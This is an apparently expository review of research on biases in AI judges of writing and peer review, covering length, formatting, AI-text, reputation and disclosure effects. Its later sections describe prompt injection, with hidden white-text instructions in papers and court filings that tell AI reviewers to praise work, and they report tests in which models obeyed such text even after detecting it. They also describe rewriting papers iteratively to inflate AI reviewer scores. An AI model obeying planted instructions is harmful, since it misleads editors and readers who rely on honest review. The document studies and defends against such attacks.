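Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people with creative writing degrees and three AI models write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 experts with the same kind of degree and 516 college-educated members of the public chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the AI models worked from instructions and examples alone, the reported odds imply that the experts chose the AI passage for writing quality about a quarter of the time, and the public about 57 percent of the time. A judge that always picked the human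 passage would therefore have agreed with the experts about three-quarters of the time, but with the public only about 43 percent of the time.

The experts also agreed with each other much more than the public did (a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08), so an AI judge can learn more from their choices. Because members of the public agreed so little, even a perfect prediction of their average preference would often be wrong about an individual reader, though this doesn't make their preferences wrong. The two groups can also prefer the same writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, the experts 58 percent of the time and the public 70 percent.

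In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain such differences by modelling the preferences of 101 readers using 17 measurable features of stories. The readers fell into two groups. Most non-experts gave more weight to readability and rich language, while most experts gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. However, the experts and non-experts had rated different collections of stories, which may explain part of the contrast.

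Changing the standard can reverse an AI judge's verdict. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), ordinary AI judges mostly rated AI-written sections of research papers above experts' sections, but scoring with rubrics fitted to expert writing ranked the experts' sections higher. A literary prize and a website that wants more readers may therefore need different judges, and each should test its judge against choices made by the people it wants to please.

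### Does fitting average taste penalise unusual work?

A judge fitted to average preference can still favour unusual stories, because readers often reward surprise. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from LitBench and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. The judge is more likely to undervalue an unusual story when readers disagree about it.

Suppose 40 percent of readers would give a strange story a 10 and the rest would give it a 3, while everyone would give a conventional story a 5. The strange story has the higher average, 5.8, but 60 percent of readers would choose the conventional one. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the strange story lower, because a choice doesn't record how strongly a reader feels. A model trained on average marks would learn to score it higher. How a model scores divisive work therefore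 depends partly on whether its developer collects choices or marks.

Unusual work can also resemble bad work. Some of the losing stories on LitBench were hard to finish because the narrative was confusing, and one had too many characters and a rapidly shifting point of view. A good experimental story might have these features on purpose, and a reward model trained on few such stories may score it lower because of them.

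In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the phrases in fiction that 26 professional writers had marked as original or as not fitting the passage. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed phrases and false alarms, GPT-5 scored about 41 for original phrases and 14 for misplaced ones, compared with about 10 and 2 for random picks. Its count of original phrases also helped predict which passages experts preferred in another collection, but its count of misplaced phrases did not. A model like this can therefore find some original phrasing, but its judgments about misplaced phrases deserve less trust.

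Researchers also cannot measure originality by counting rare word combinations. Saakyan and colleagues found that the writers considered only about 9 percent of the rarest phrases creative. A quarter of the phrases that at least one writer considered creative were more predictable than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance.

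*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant also makes it prefer predictable stories. The study followed two families of small models through this training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but when the models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. For pairs that differed widely in predictability, the data rule out growth of more than about five points. Larger models may behave differently, and the study had no human ratings of the stories being judged.

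The wording of the question made a bigger difference. The trained models preferred a story to the same words in random order at least 88 percent of the time when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", none of them reliably preferred the story, and one picked the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to test whether a small model prefers real stories to scrambled ones before using it to judge creativity.

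Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to isolate a preference for predictability by producing pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They could not, because too many of the less predictable stories stopped making sense. They suggest using a stronger AI writer, or human-written stories that people have rated for quality.

A fuller test would need at least ten readers per story from each group whose taste matters, and experts to rate how unusual each story is. Researchers could then compare the AI judge's scores for unusual and conventional stories that received the same average mark from readers. If the unusual stories scored lower even when readers agreed about them, the judge would be undervaluing unusual work. If only those that divided readers scored lower, the cause would more likely be the way the training data combined readers' opinions. LitBench has plenty of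 human-written stories for such a test, but its upvotes can't replace readers' marks, because they don't show whether people who didn't vote disliked a story or never read it.

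## Features that change a score without changing quality

Some features of a text can be changed on their own. For example, a researcher can add headings to an essay without changing its sentences and see whether the AI judge's mark changes. It is harder to test whether the judge undervalues unusual stories, because two stories never differ only in how unusual they are.

A change in the mark does not prove bias, since headings may really make the essay easier to follow. Careful human readers therefore need to mark both versions too:

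bias = (AI mark after the change − AI mark before) − (human mark after − human mark before)

Suppose adding headings to essays raises an AI's average mark from 6.0 to 6.8 out of 10, and teachers' average from 6.0 to 6.2. The teachers' increase of 0.2 reflects how much the headings help a reader, and the other 0.6 of the AI's increase is bias. The AI also has to mark some unchanged essays twice, to measure how much its marks vary when nothing has changed.

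The test misses any bias that the AI judge shares with people. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) cites a finding that papers look like better research when formatted in LaTeX, typesetting software popular with mathematicians. An AI judge that favored LaTeX papers to the same degree would pass the test.

### Length, vocabulary and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models as judges between April and June 2025, using AI-written answers to questions. To isolate the effect of length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, expand 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores for GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) were too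 close to zero to show a preference.

The judges that favoured padded answers could still detect missing content. When Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40 percent of their length, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. No human readers compared the expanded answers with the originals, so the judges' preference for longer answers may partly have been a preference for useful explanation. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did compare judges with people, and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two small models favoured them slightly less than people did.

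In OpRaise's study, AI judges gave higher marks to university essays with a wider vocabulary, but those essays may have been better in other ways. In a controlled test, Xu, Li and colleagues (*Inside the Unfair Judge*, 2026) had a model add a few scholarly terms to answers, and a human evaluation confirmed that this had not changed their quality. Scores from Llama 3.1 8B rose by only about 0.17 on a 1-to-10 scale, averaged over nine sets of questions.

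Formatting had a much larger effect in Soumik's tests. Each judge compared plain prose and markdown (a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type) versions of the same content, in both orders. The bias towards markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Soumik and a volunteer then compared 30 of the pairs, without knowing in advance which side would have the markdown. They chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time. GPT-4o chose it in 53 percent of the same pairs, and the other four judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent. With so few pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57 and 73 percent, but not the gap between 57 and 97. The two people agreed only 53 percent of the time, which suggests that the format made little difference to them.

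The preference also depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference, Gemini's was much weaker (0.25) and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Each figure comes from 20 comparisons, so they are rough. Still, bullet points would probably raise the score of a pupil's story less than that of a technical report.

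### A taste for AI-written text

If an AI judge gives higher scores to writing in an AI style, people who write without AI will be at a disadvantage. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference by showing models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI. The models were asked to choose between them as if they described different items. The table gives the results for descriptions written by GPT-4.

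| Item described | People chose the AI version | AI judges chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% |
| Research paper (abstract) | 61% | 78% |
| Film (plot summary) | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the AI judges' preference may be partly deserved. The remaining 17 points are the estimate of bias, which is rough because only 13 people took part, six for each kind of text. The two descriptions could also differ in content. For the films, the models received only a title and a year, so an AI summary might describe different events from the human one.

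*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of human preferences. In the study, 105 researchers compared literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic, in fields they knew. People wrote some of the drafts and nine AI systems wrote the rest. The AI drafts won only 208 of 904 decided comparisons against human ones. The human drafts had an Elo rating of 1669 and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, had 1449, which means a human draft would beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78 percent of the time.

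The team then had Qwen3 235B judge 500 of the comparisons. In its ranking, GPT-5.2 had 2490 points and the human drafts had 310, a gap that means a human draft would almost never beat one by GPT-5.2. But its published ratings put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of adjacent systems swapped, so a developer who tested this judge only on AI drafts would have thought it excellent.

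The human and AI drafts differed in content as well as style, so it isn't clear which differences led Qwen to rate the human drafts lower. Pairs of experts agreed on 86 percent of the overall verdicts, so noise in their opinions can't fully explain their disagreement with Qwen. Llama 3.3 70B also favored AI writing, giving AI-written stories perfect marks for creativity when readers did not.

The preference may matter less in real peer review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites a 2026 analysis in which reviews written with AI help seemed lenient towards papers written with AI help. The leniency disappeared once the analysis accounted for the papers' quality.

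### Does a model prefer its own writing?

A model might favor AI writing in general or its own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the data from Laurito and colleagues to distinguish these two preferences. The same five models had written and judged the descriptions, giving 25 combinations of writer and judge for each kind of item. Some models write descriptions that score well with every judge, and some judges favor AI text more than others do. After adjusting for both, Żatuchin tested whether the five combinations in which a model judged its own text had higher scores than the other 20.

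The models hardly favored their own text, choosing it 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6 points. For the paper abstracts, the figure was −1.0. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

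Newer models may behave differently. In October 2026 Popov had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models write 90 texts and then mark all of them from 0 to 10. GPT-6.1 Sol marked texts by its own company's model 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected. The study had no human marks, and the models scored only AI texts instead of choosing between AI and human ones, so it does not contradict Żatuchin's result.

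An AI judge can also be right to prefer its own text. Żatuchin cites work on questions with checkable answers, where strong judges mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. Essays can't be checked this way, so a researcher would need human marks to tell good judgment from bias.

### Reputations, sources and filenames

Information presented alongside a text can change its score even when the text stays the same. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 600 ICLR submissions. Each model saw the same title, abstract and introduction with different descriptions of the author, ranging from a researcher with few publications to a senior one with over 100,000 citations.

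Four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the famous author higher, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5. The effect remained when the models had the whole paper. Its size is uncertain, because the study reports an average gap of 0.32 in one comparison and about 0.2 in another that should have used the same set-up.

A reviewer's job is to rate the paper in hand, so an author's fame should not affect the score. Famous researchers may write better papers on average, but a reviewer should already be able to see that quality in the paper itself. At a conference with a fixed number of places, any bonus for known authors also takes places from unknown ones.

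The team compared this with human reviewers using papers already posted online, where a reviewer could find out who wrote them. The link between reputation and ratings was slightly stronger for these papers than for the others. Over the full range of reputations, the difference was 0.06 to 0.19 points, concentrated near the acceptance line. Human reviewers may therefore be less affected than the models, but many of them probably never looked up the authors, whereas the models were given the description.

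Xu and colleagues attached other kinds of information to answers to test questions. A note that 87 percent of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score Llama 3.1 8B gave it by 1.56 points out of 10. A note that 92 percent had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46, perhaps because such a note looks like an advertisement. All seven judges in the study reacted more to unfavourable information than to favourable. GPT-4.1 reacted least, with its scores falling by 0.36 points on average after unfavourable changes and rising by 0.02 after favourable ones.

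A filename can slightly change the score a model gives a text. Popov asked three models to mark the writing in four of his own texts, which had never been online, from 0 to 10. The filename attributed each text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a person called Sergey or Chen, or nobody. He repeated each combination 152 times, enough to detect very small effects. An AI name lowered the marks by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised them by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with the name Sergey or no name.

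The effects on individual texts were larger than those averages. Changing the name from Sergey to Chen raised Gemini's mark for one text by 0.24 points and lowered it for another by 0.35, so the average effect was close to zero. Changing the filename moved Claude's average mark for one text by as much as 0.85 points, although its averages for the best and worst texts were only 1.9 points apart. A school that checked only the average difference between names would miss that individual pupils were gaining or losing marks.

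Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a small follow-up with one text, Claude's marks changed by more than a point depending on whether it received the text in a plain request, through another AI agent or as an uploaded file. The way a text reaches the judge can therefore affect its mark more than the name on it does.

### Telling an AI reviewer that AI did the work

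From 2027, every paper submitted to ICLR must include a section on how its authors used AI. If AI reviewers mark down papers for what that section contains, authors will be penalized for disclosing honestly. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested for this by replacing the text of the section in 150 ICLR submissions and leaving the rest of each paper unchanged.

They based most of the new statements on real ones. One said that no AI was used, and others said that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research. A stronger statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme statement said that AI had done everything. In October and November 2026, six AI reviewers gave two independent ratings to each version of a paper they saw, for a total of 23,652 reviews.

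The reviewers differed widely in severity. The table shows their average ratings (0 to 10) when the statement reported no AI use, and how the ratings changed under three other statements. These results are for reviewers that gave a rating without first writing a review.

| Reviewer | Average, no AI | Rated weak accept or higher | Writing help | AI agent | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
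| Jev | 8.43 | 99% | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |

Help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. The study was large enough to rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.2 points. The AI agent statement significantly lowered the ratings from Jev, Argon and Sonnet. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when AI had done everything.

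The choice of reviewer affects a paper's score far more than a statement that an agent was used. An average paper would get about 8 from Flash and 4 from Haiku, a gap many times larger than the agent penalty. But if the same reviewer rates every paper, its severity affects them all equally, and a small penalty can decide which are accepted. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4 percent of papers on one AI reviewer's rating, then had one accepted paper at a time disclose the use of an agent. Argon rejected 16 more of every 100 accepted papers with the disclosure than when it simply reviewed them again, Sonnet 18 more and Jev 13 more.

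Jev's figure rose from 13 to 77 when the researchers used its probability-weighted average rating instead of its most likely rating. The weighted average separates papers more finely, which is usually an advantage, but with it a slight bias can also reorder papers that are nearly tied.

Trusting a paper less because an AI ran the experiments may not be a bias, since a careful human reviewer might also worry about errors that nobody noticed. The researchers answer that such doubt should lead a reviewer to check the data and code, and the AI reviewers checked neither. No human reviewers took part, so we don't know whether people would have reacted less strongly. The study also used only one wording for each level of AI use. Of the statements that reported AI use, only the most extreme one lacked a sentence in which the authors took responsibility, and this may have added to the penalty.

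AI judges can favour AI-written text and still give it lower marks when it is labelled as AI-written. On Popov's 90 AI-written texts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon gave extra marks to text written by their own companies' models, but all three judges gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI instead of a person.

### Why these biases arise

AI judges may favor AI writing because it is familiar. Żatuchin cites a 2024 study by Koki Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. A model can easily predict its own writing and that of other models trained on similar material. This would explain why the five models in the reanalysis all favored AI writing but did not favor their own text over that of other models.

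Familiarity explains only some of these effects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave lower scores to texts from its own model family, and a filename changes the score without changing how predictable the text is. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which polished AI prose makes a judge think better of whatever it describes. Models may also overgeneralize from people's choices. Headings and lists often help in technical answers, and a model that learned to reward them there may also reward them where they don't help.

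Xu and colleagues looked for the cause inside three mid-sized open models. A model's intermediate results, as it processes a text, are long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for the same answer with and without a biasing feature, such as a note about other reviewers' opinions. Each feature shifted the numbers in a characteristic direction, which became clearer in the later stages of processing.

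They then changed the numbers directly:

new state = old state + strength × direction

Adding the direction for a harmful feature made the model score a clean answer as if it contained the feature. Subtracting the direction from an answer that did contain the feature returned the score to nearly normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, and the direction for a different feature had less than half the effect.

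The researchers found the directions in cases where the feature had already changed the score a lot, so one would expect the directions to influence scores. Stronger evidence comes from three sets of questions that they had not used to find the directions. On these, a simple formula based on the directions predicted which answers would lose marks. Given one answer that lost marks and one that did not, the formula correctly identified which was which 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a language model that read the text. So the bias in these models is a specific, detectable process rather than random error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the features may also affect scores in other ways, and much larger models may work differently.

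### Which biases have shrunk

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) is the best comparison of older and newer AI judges. For two judges from 2024, swapping the order of two answers changed 21 and 37 more verdicts per 100 than would change by chance, compared with only 1 to 6 more for five judges from 2026. By the study's standard, both older judges had position bias and none of the newer ones did.

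In the study's standard length test, one of the two older judges showed a length bias and none of the newer ones did. But when the researchers padded the better of the two answers, the newer judges changed an extra 10 to 19 verdicts per 100, compared with 4 and 7 for the older ones. Many of these changes probably went against the padded answer, because a good judge usually picks the better answer to begin with. Newer judges may have gone from favoring length to penalizing padding, which would often be reasonable, but not when the padded answer is still the better one.

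Length bias depends on the judge's strength as well as its age. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 in the very small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax models. All these figures come from questions with fairly definite answers, so they are weak evidence about how AI systems judge essays.

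Other biases remain in newer models. Changing the tone of an answer changed an extra 29 to 38 verdicts per 100 in the newer judges, about as many as in the worse of the two older ones (30). The reputation, filename and disclosure effects all appeared in models released in 2026.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

The surest way to stop the author's name or an AI-use statement from affecting a score is to withhold it from the judge. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* recommends that conferences collect AI-use statements without passing them on, and Popov similarly suggests scrambling filenames and other hidden information. Style is harder to remove. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced judges' preference for their own answers by only a third to a half.

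Asking an AI judge for its reasons before its verdict reduces some biases. In Soumik's tests, step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the disclosure study, Flash's penalty for AI-written papers fell from 4.12 points to 0.51 when it wrote a review before rating. The penalties given by Haiku, Sonnet and Argon also fell, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not.

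A remedy for one bias can make another worse. Step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. Soumik also combined reasoning, a rubric and judging the texts in both orders. This raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0 to 69.5 percent on one set of answers, but slightly increased its preference for markdown, to 0.73. Better agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that a bias has gone, and each bias needs its own test after any change to the prompt.

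Giving the AI judge examples of expert judgments produced the largest measured improvement. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen research suggestions from human-written reviews, along with earlier expert-judged comparisons that were similar in topic or structure. The rank correlation between Qwen's overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792. The same number of randomly chosen examples helped less. The method requires a collection of expert judgments, and the team warns that it could teach a judge to favour fashionable topics and familiar structures.

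Using several models instead of one only partly solves the problem. In Popov's first study, AI filenames shifted the three judges' marks in different directions, so averaging the marks would cancel some of the effect. Averaging would do little to reduce the tendency to favor AI writing, because all five models in Żatuchin's reanalysis showed it.

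## How authors can raise a score without improving the work

A writer who knows an AI judge's biases can write for the judge instead of the reader. Some authors have hidden instructions to an AI reviewer inside their papers. Authors can also reword a paper until an AI reviewer gives it a higher score, which breaks no rule and is much harder to detect than hidden instructions.

### Hidden instructions

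A language model receives the reviewer's request and the submitted paper as one long text, so it can treat a sentence in the paper as part of the request. Planting a sentence for this purpose is called prompt injection. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Jones's *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (2026) that authors have often used white type, or type too small to read. The model still processes these words because they remain in the file, even though a person can't see them.

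The first cases of hidden prompts to attract wide attention were in preprints, papers that authors post online before journal review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) discusses 18 that came to light in July 2025. An earlier news report had counted 17, from 14 institutions. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a fair way to catch reviewers who were using AI when they shouldn't.

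Lin rejects the defence that the hidden instructions were traps for reviewers who use AI, because the instructions consistently asked for something that benefited the authors. A trap has to make the AI leave a recognisable sign in its review, such as an odd phrase, and some conference organisers have set traps like this. A demand for praise can't serve that purpose, because an editor can't tell an AI's praise from a person's. The trick works only if a reviewer hands the paper to an AI. The ICLR 2026 rules treat hidden instructions as collusion and hold both the authors and the reviewer accountable.

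In October 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper with hidden text telling an AI to write a positive review and leave out anything negative. Marketing professor Zeynep Arsel pointed out the text on LinkedIn, and the publisher retracted the paper in November, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The authors had confirmed adding the text, in white one-point type, to a revised manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting. Arsel said the final copy-editing seemed to have failed too.

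Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, searched Google Scholar for hidden instructions. In one preprint he found a tiny text box inside a figure, exactly the same colour as the graph around it. The journal version did not contain the box.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. Brown found his example by searching the file for the word "Ignore", which would miss any instruction worded differently. It is also unclear whether any reviewer used an AI to read these papers and, if so, whether it followed the instructions.

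People have also hidden instructions to AI models in court filings. In July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut filed a motion with white text telling any AI model to agree with the motion, according to the technology news site Techdirt. The judge noticed the text, and the man said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, much as the preprint author claimed to be testing reviewers. He then admitted that he had hidden more text in later filings as a joke. Earlier that year, a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers for using hidden instructions.

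### How often AI reviewers obey

The largest test of hidden instructions in medical papers is Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. In July and August 2025 they asked four models whether a journal should accept or reject each of 180 manuscripts. They then hid an instruction in each manuscript to recommend the opposite and asked again. Finally, they repeated the request with a warning to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

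| Model | Changed its recommendation | Changed it despite the warning | Noticed the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 39% | 99% |

A model could detect the instruction and still follow it. DeepSeek reported the instruction in most manuscripts and followed it almost every time. Claude refused to review 19 manuscripts on ethical grounds, and no other model refused any.

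A warning seems to help a good deal against hidden instructions to recommend acceptance, the kind an author would use, though the numbers are small. In the study by Tomazini and colleagues, 77 of the 720 tests used such an instruction. In those, the models changed their recommendation 58 times without a warning (75 percent) and 31 times with one (40 percent). Claude's count fell from 15 of 32 to 3. The researchers conclude that a warning makes little difference, because the overall rate of changed recommendations across all four models fell only from 84 to 77 percent. But most of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, because the models had initially accepted 89 percent of the manuscripts. The researchers also never asked a model the same question twice without hidden text, so a few of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

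Hidden text can also make an AI reviewer overlook faults. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, took one urology paper, planted flaws in some copies, and hid a sentence of praise in others. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 5, and acceptance recommendations from the three models tested went from none to nearly all. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw in the methods section fell from 56 to 26 percent. A stricter prompt asking for criticism did not solve the problem. Under that prompt, GPT-4o mini still hardly ever recommended outright acceptance, but it asked for only minor revisions every time. The results all come from variants of a single paper and from small, older models.

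None of these tests covers the models that reviewers were using in late 2026, which may be harder to fool. Techdirt reports that lawyers tried hidden text on several systems and found that some quickly spotted it and others did not. A conference can also check for hidden text without relying on the model, by using a program that compares the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page and flags any difference. Under its 2026 rules, the computer vision conference CVPR can reject a paper without review for a hidden instruction, and the machine learning conference ICML can extend the rejection to an author's other submissions.

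### Rewriting the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) took 80 papers that conferences had rejected and changed only the abstracts, which made up about 3.5 percent of the text. People had written half of the papers and AI the other half. For each paper, a model wrote about 20 versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer rated the paper with each version, and the software kept the one with the highest rating. The team tried this with three kinds of rewriting: keeping the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution.

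They then compared eight AI reviews of each original paper with eight of its rewritten version. With the best of the three kinds of rewriting, ratings rose significantly for about 38 percent of the papers. Chance explains some of these successes but not most of them, because a paper whose rating had not really changed would pass the statistical test at most 5 percent of the time, or at most 15 percent with three attempts. Successful rewrites raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, though the average over all the papers must have been lower. Optimising one abstract took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

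Writing a new abstract from a summary worked better than any other method, including exaggeration. Many of the abstracts also raised the ratings given by models that had not been used to choose them, though less often than with the models that had. An author would therefore not need to know which AI a conference uses.

The method did much less for published journal articles. Among 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, ratings rose significantly for four with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance alone would produce one in 20. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read. Most had presumably also been carefully edited already.

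### Rewriting the whole paper

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a model rewrite much more of each paper. The model could reframe the introduction, discussion and account of earlier work, and reword the methods, but could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. After each revision, it used new AI reviews to plan the next, for up to eight rounds. Across more than 500 recent preprints, ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1 percent of papers gained at least a point. That share was 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58 percent for GPT-5-mini.

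The revisions increased praise more reliably than they reduced criticism. The reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86.1 percent of rounds, but harsher about its weaknesses in 31.6 percent. Sometimes the overall rating rose even as the criticism became harsher. The AI reviewers still noticed concrete gaps, such as experiments on a single dataset, and the ratings of papers with such gaps stopped rising at about 5 to 5.5.

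In one case, a paper's score rose from 3 to 6. The first review criticized the paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the next review repeated that description as a strength and criticized the narrow testing more mildly. Changes like this, which affected how a reviewer interpreted the paper, raised scores more often than polishing sentences or formatting tables.

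A third study, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested particular features of the writing and found much smaller effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 submissions to ICLR 2026. Each rewrite strengthened or weakened one feature and was supposed to leave the science unchanged. Five AI reviewers then rated the rewrites. The table shows the average change in rating on a scale up to 10.

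| What the rewrite changed | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on how well the results compare | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness of the claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Difficult words and long sentences had almost no effect on ratings. Cautious claims about novelty or breadth lowered a paper's ratings more than bold claims raised them. Telling the reviewers not to reward presentation lowered their ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently reduce the effect of presentation on those ratings.

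Some rewrites lowered scores even when they changed every feature in the favourable direction. Ratings rose by an average of 0.38 when Opus 4.8 made all six changes at once, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did, and Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of the GPT-5.5 versions fell slightly. Papers that started with a high AI rating also tended to lose points, while those with a low one gained. Li, Wang and colleagues treat the starting score as a strong influence on how a paper's rating responds to rewriting, but much of the pattern is probably chance. The number of reviews works out to about one for each combination of reviewer, prompt and version, and a paper that gets an unusually high rating the first time will usually get a lower one the second time, even if the text stays the same. Papers that started at 3 or below mostly gained points even when the rewrite was meant to weaken them.

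The gap between gains of 0.2 and 1.2 comes largely from using the judge during the rewriting. When Yang and colleagues tried a single rewrite based on one round of reviews, ratings rose by only 0.33 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5, close to the gains in the study of rhetoric. When they revised the same papers repeatedly, checking the new score each time and keeping whatever worked, ratings rose by 1.53 and 1.02.

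### Gaming or better writing?

A clearer paper deserves a somewhat higher rating because readers can understand and check it more easily. So a higher AI score after rewriting is not necessarily a mistake. By the test from the previous section, bias is only the part of the gain that exceeds what careful human reviewers would give.

Neither of the two studies with the large gains measured how human ratings changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that experts would rate the original and rewritten versions about the same. But for their most successful kind of rewriting, they asked for a clear, precise and persuasive abstract that stayed faithful to the paper, as a good editor would. Such editing may raise human ratings too. In an experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite, economists gave higher ratings to working papers that had been edited for language.

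Ordinary revision also accounts for a good part of the gains in the study of whole papers. An AI agent that revised papers repeatedly, with no instruction to manipulate the reviewer, raised ratings by 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, more than half the gain from the deliberate attack on the same papers. A conscientious author who uses AI reviews to improve a draft would do something very similar.

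The strongest evidence of gaming is that rewording the abstracts raised AI reviewers' marks for soundness and contribution more than their marks for presentation. Rewording an abstract can't make an experiment sounder. A better abstract might help a reviewer see why the experiment is sound, but then the presentation mark would probably rise at least as much. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the old ones by a standard measure, although that measure only captures how predictable the words are.

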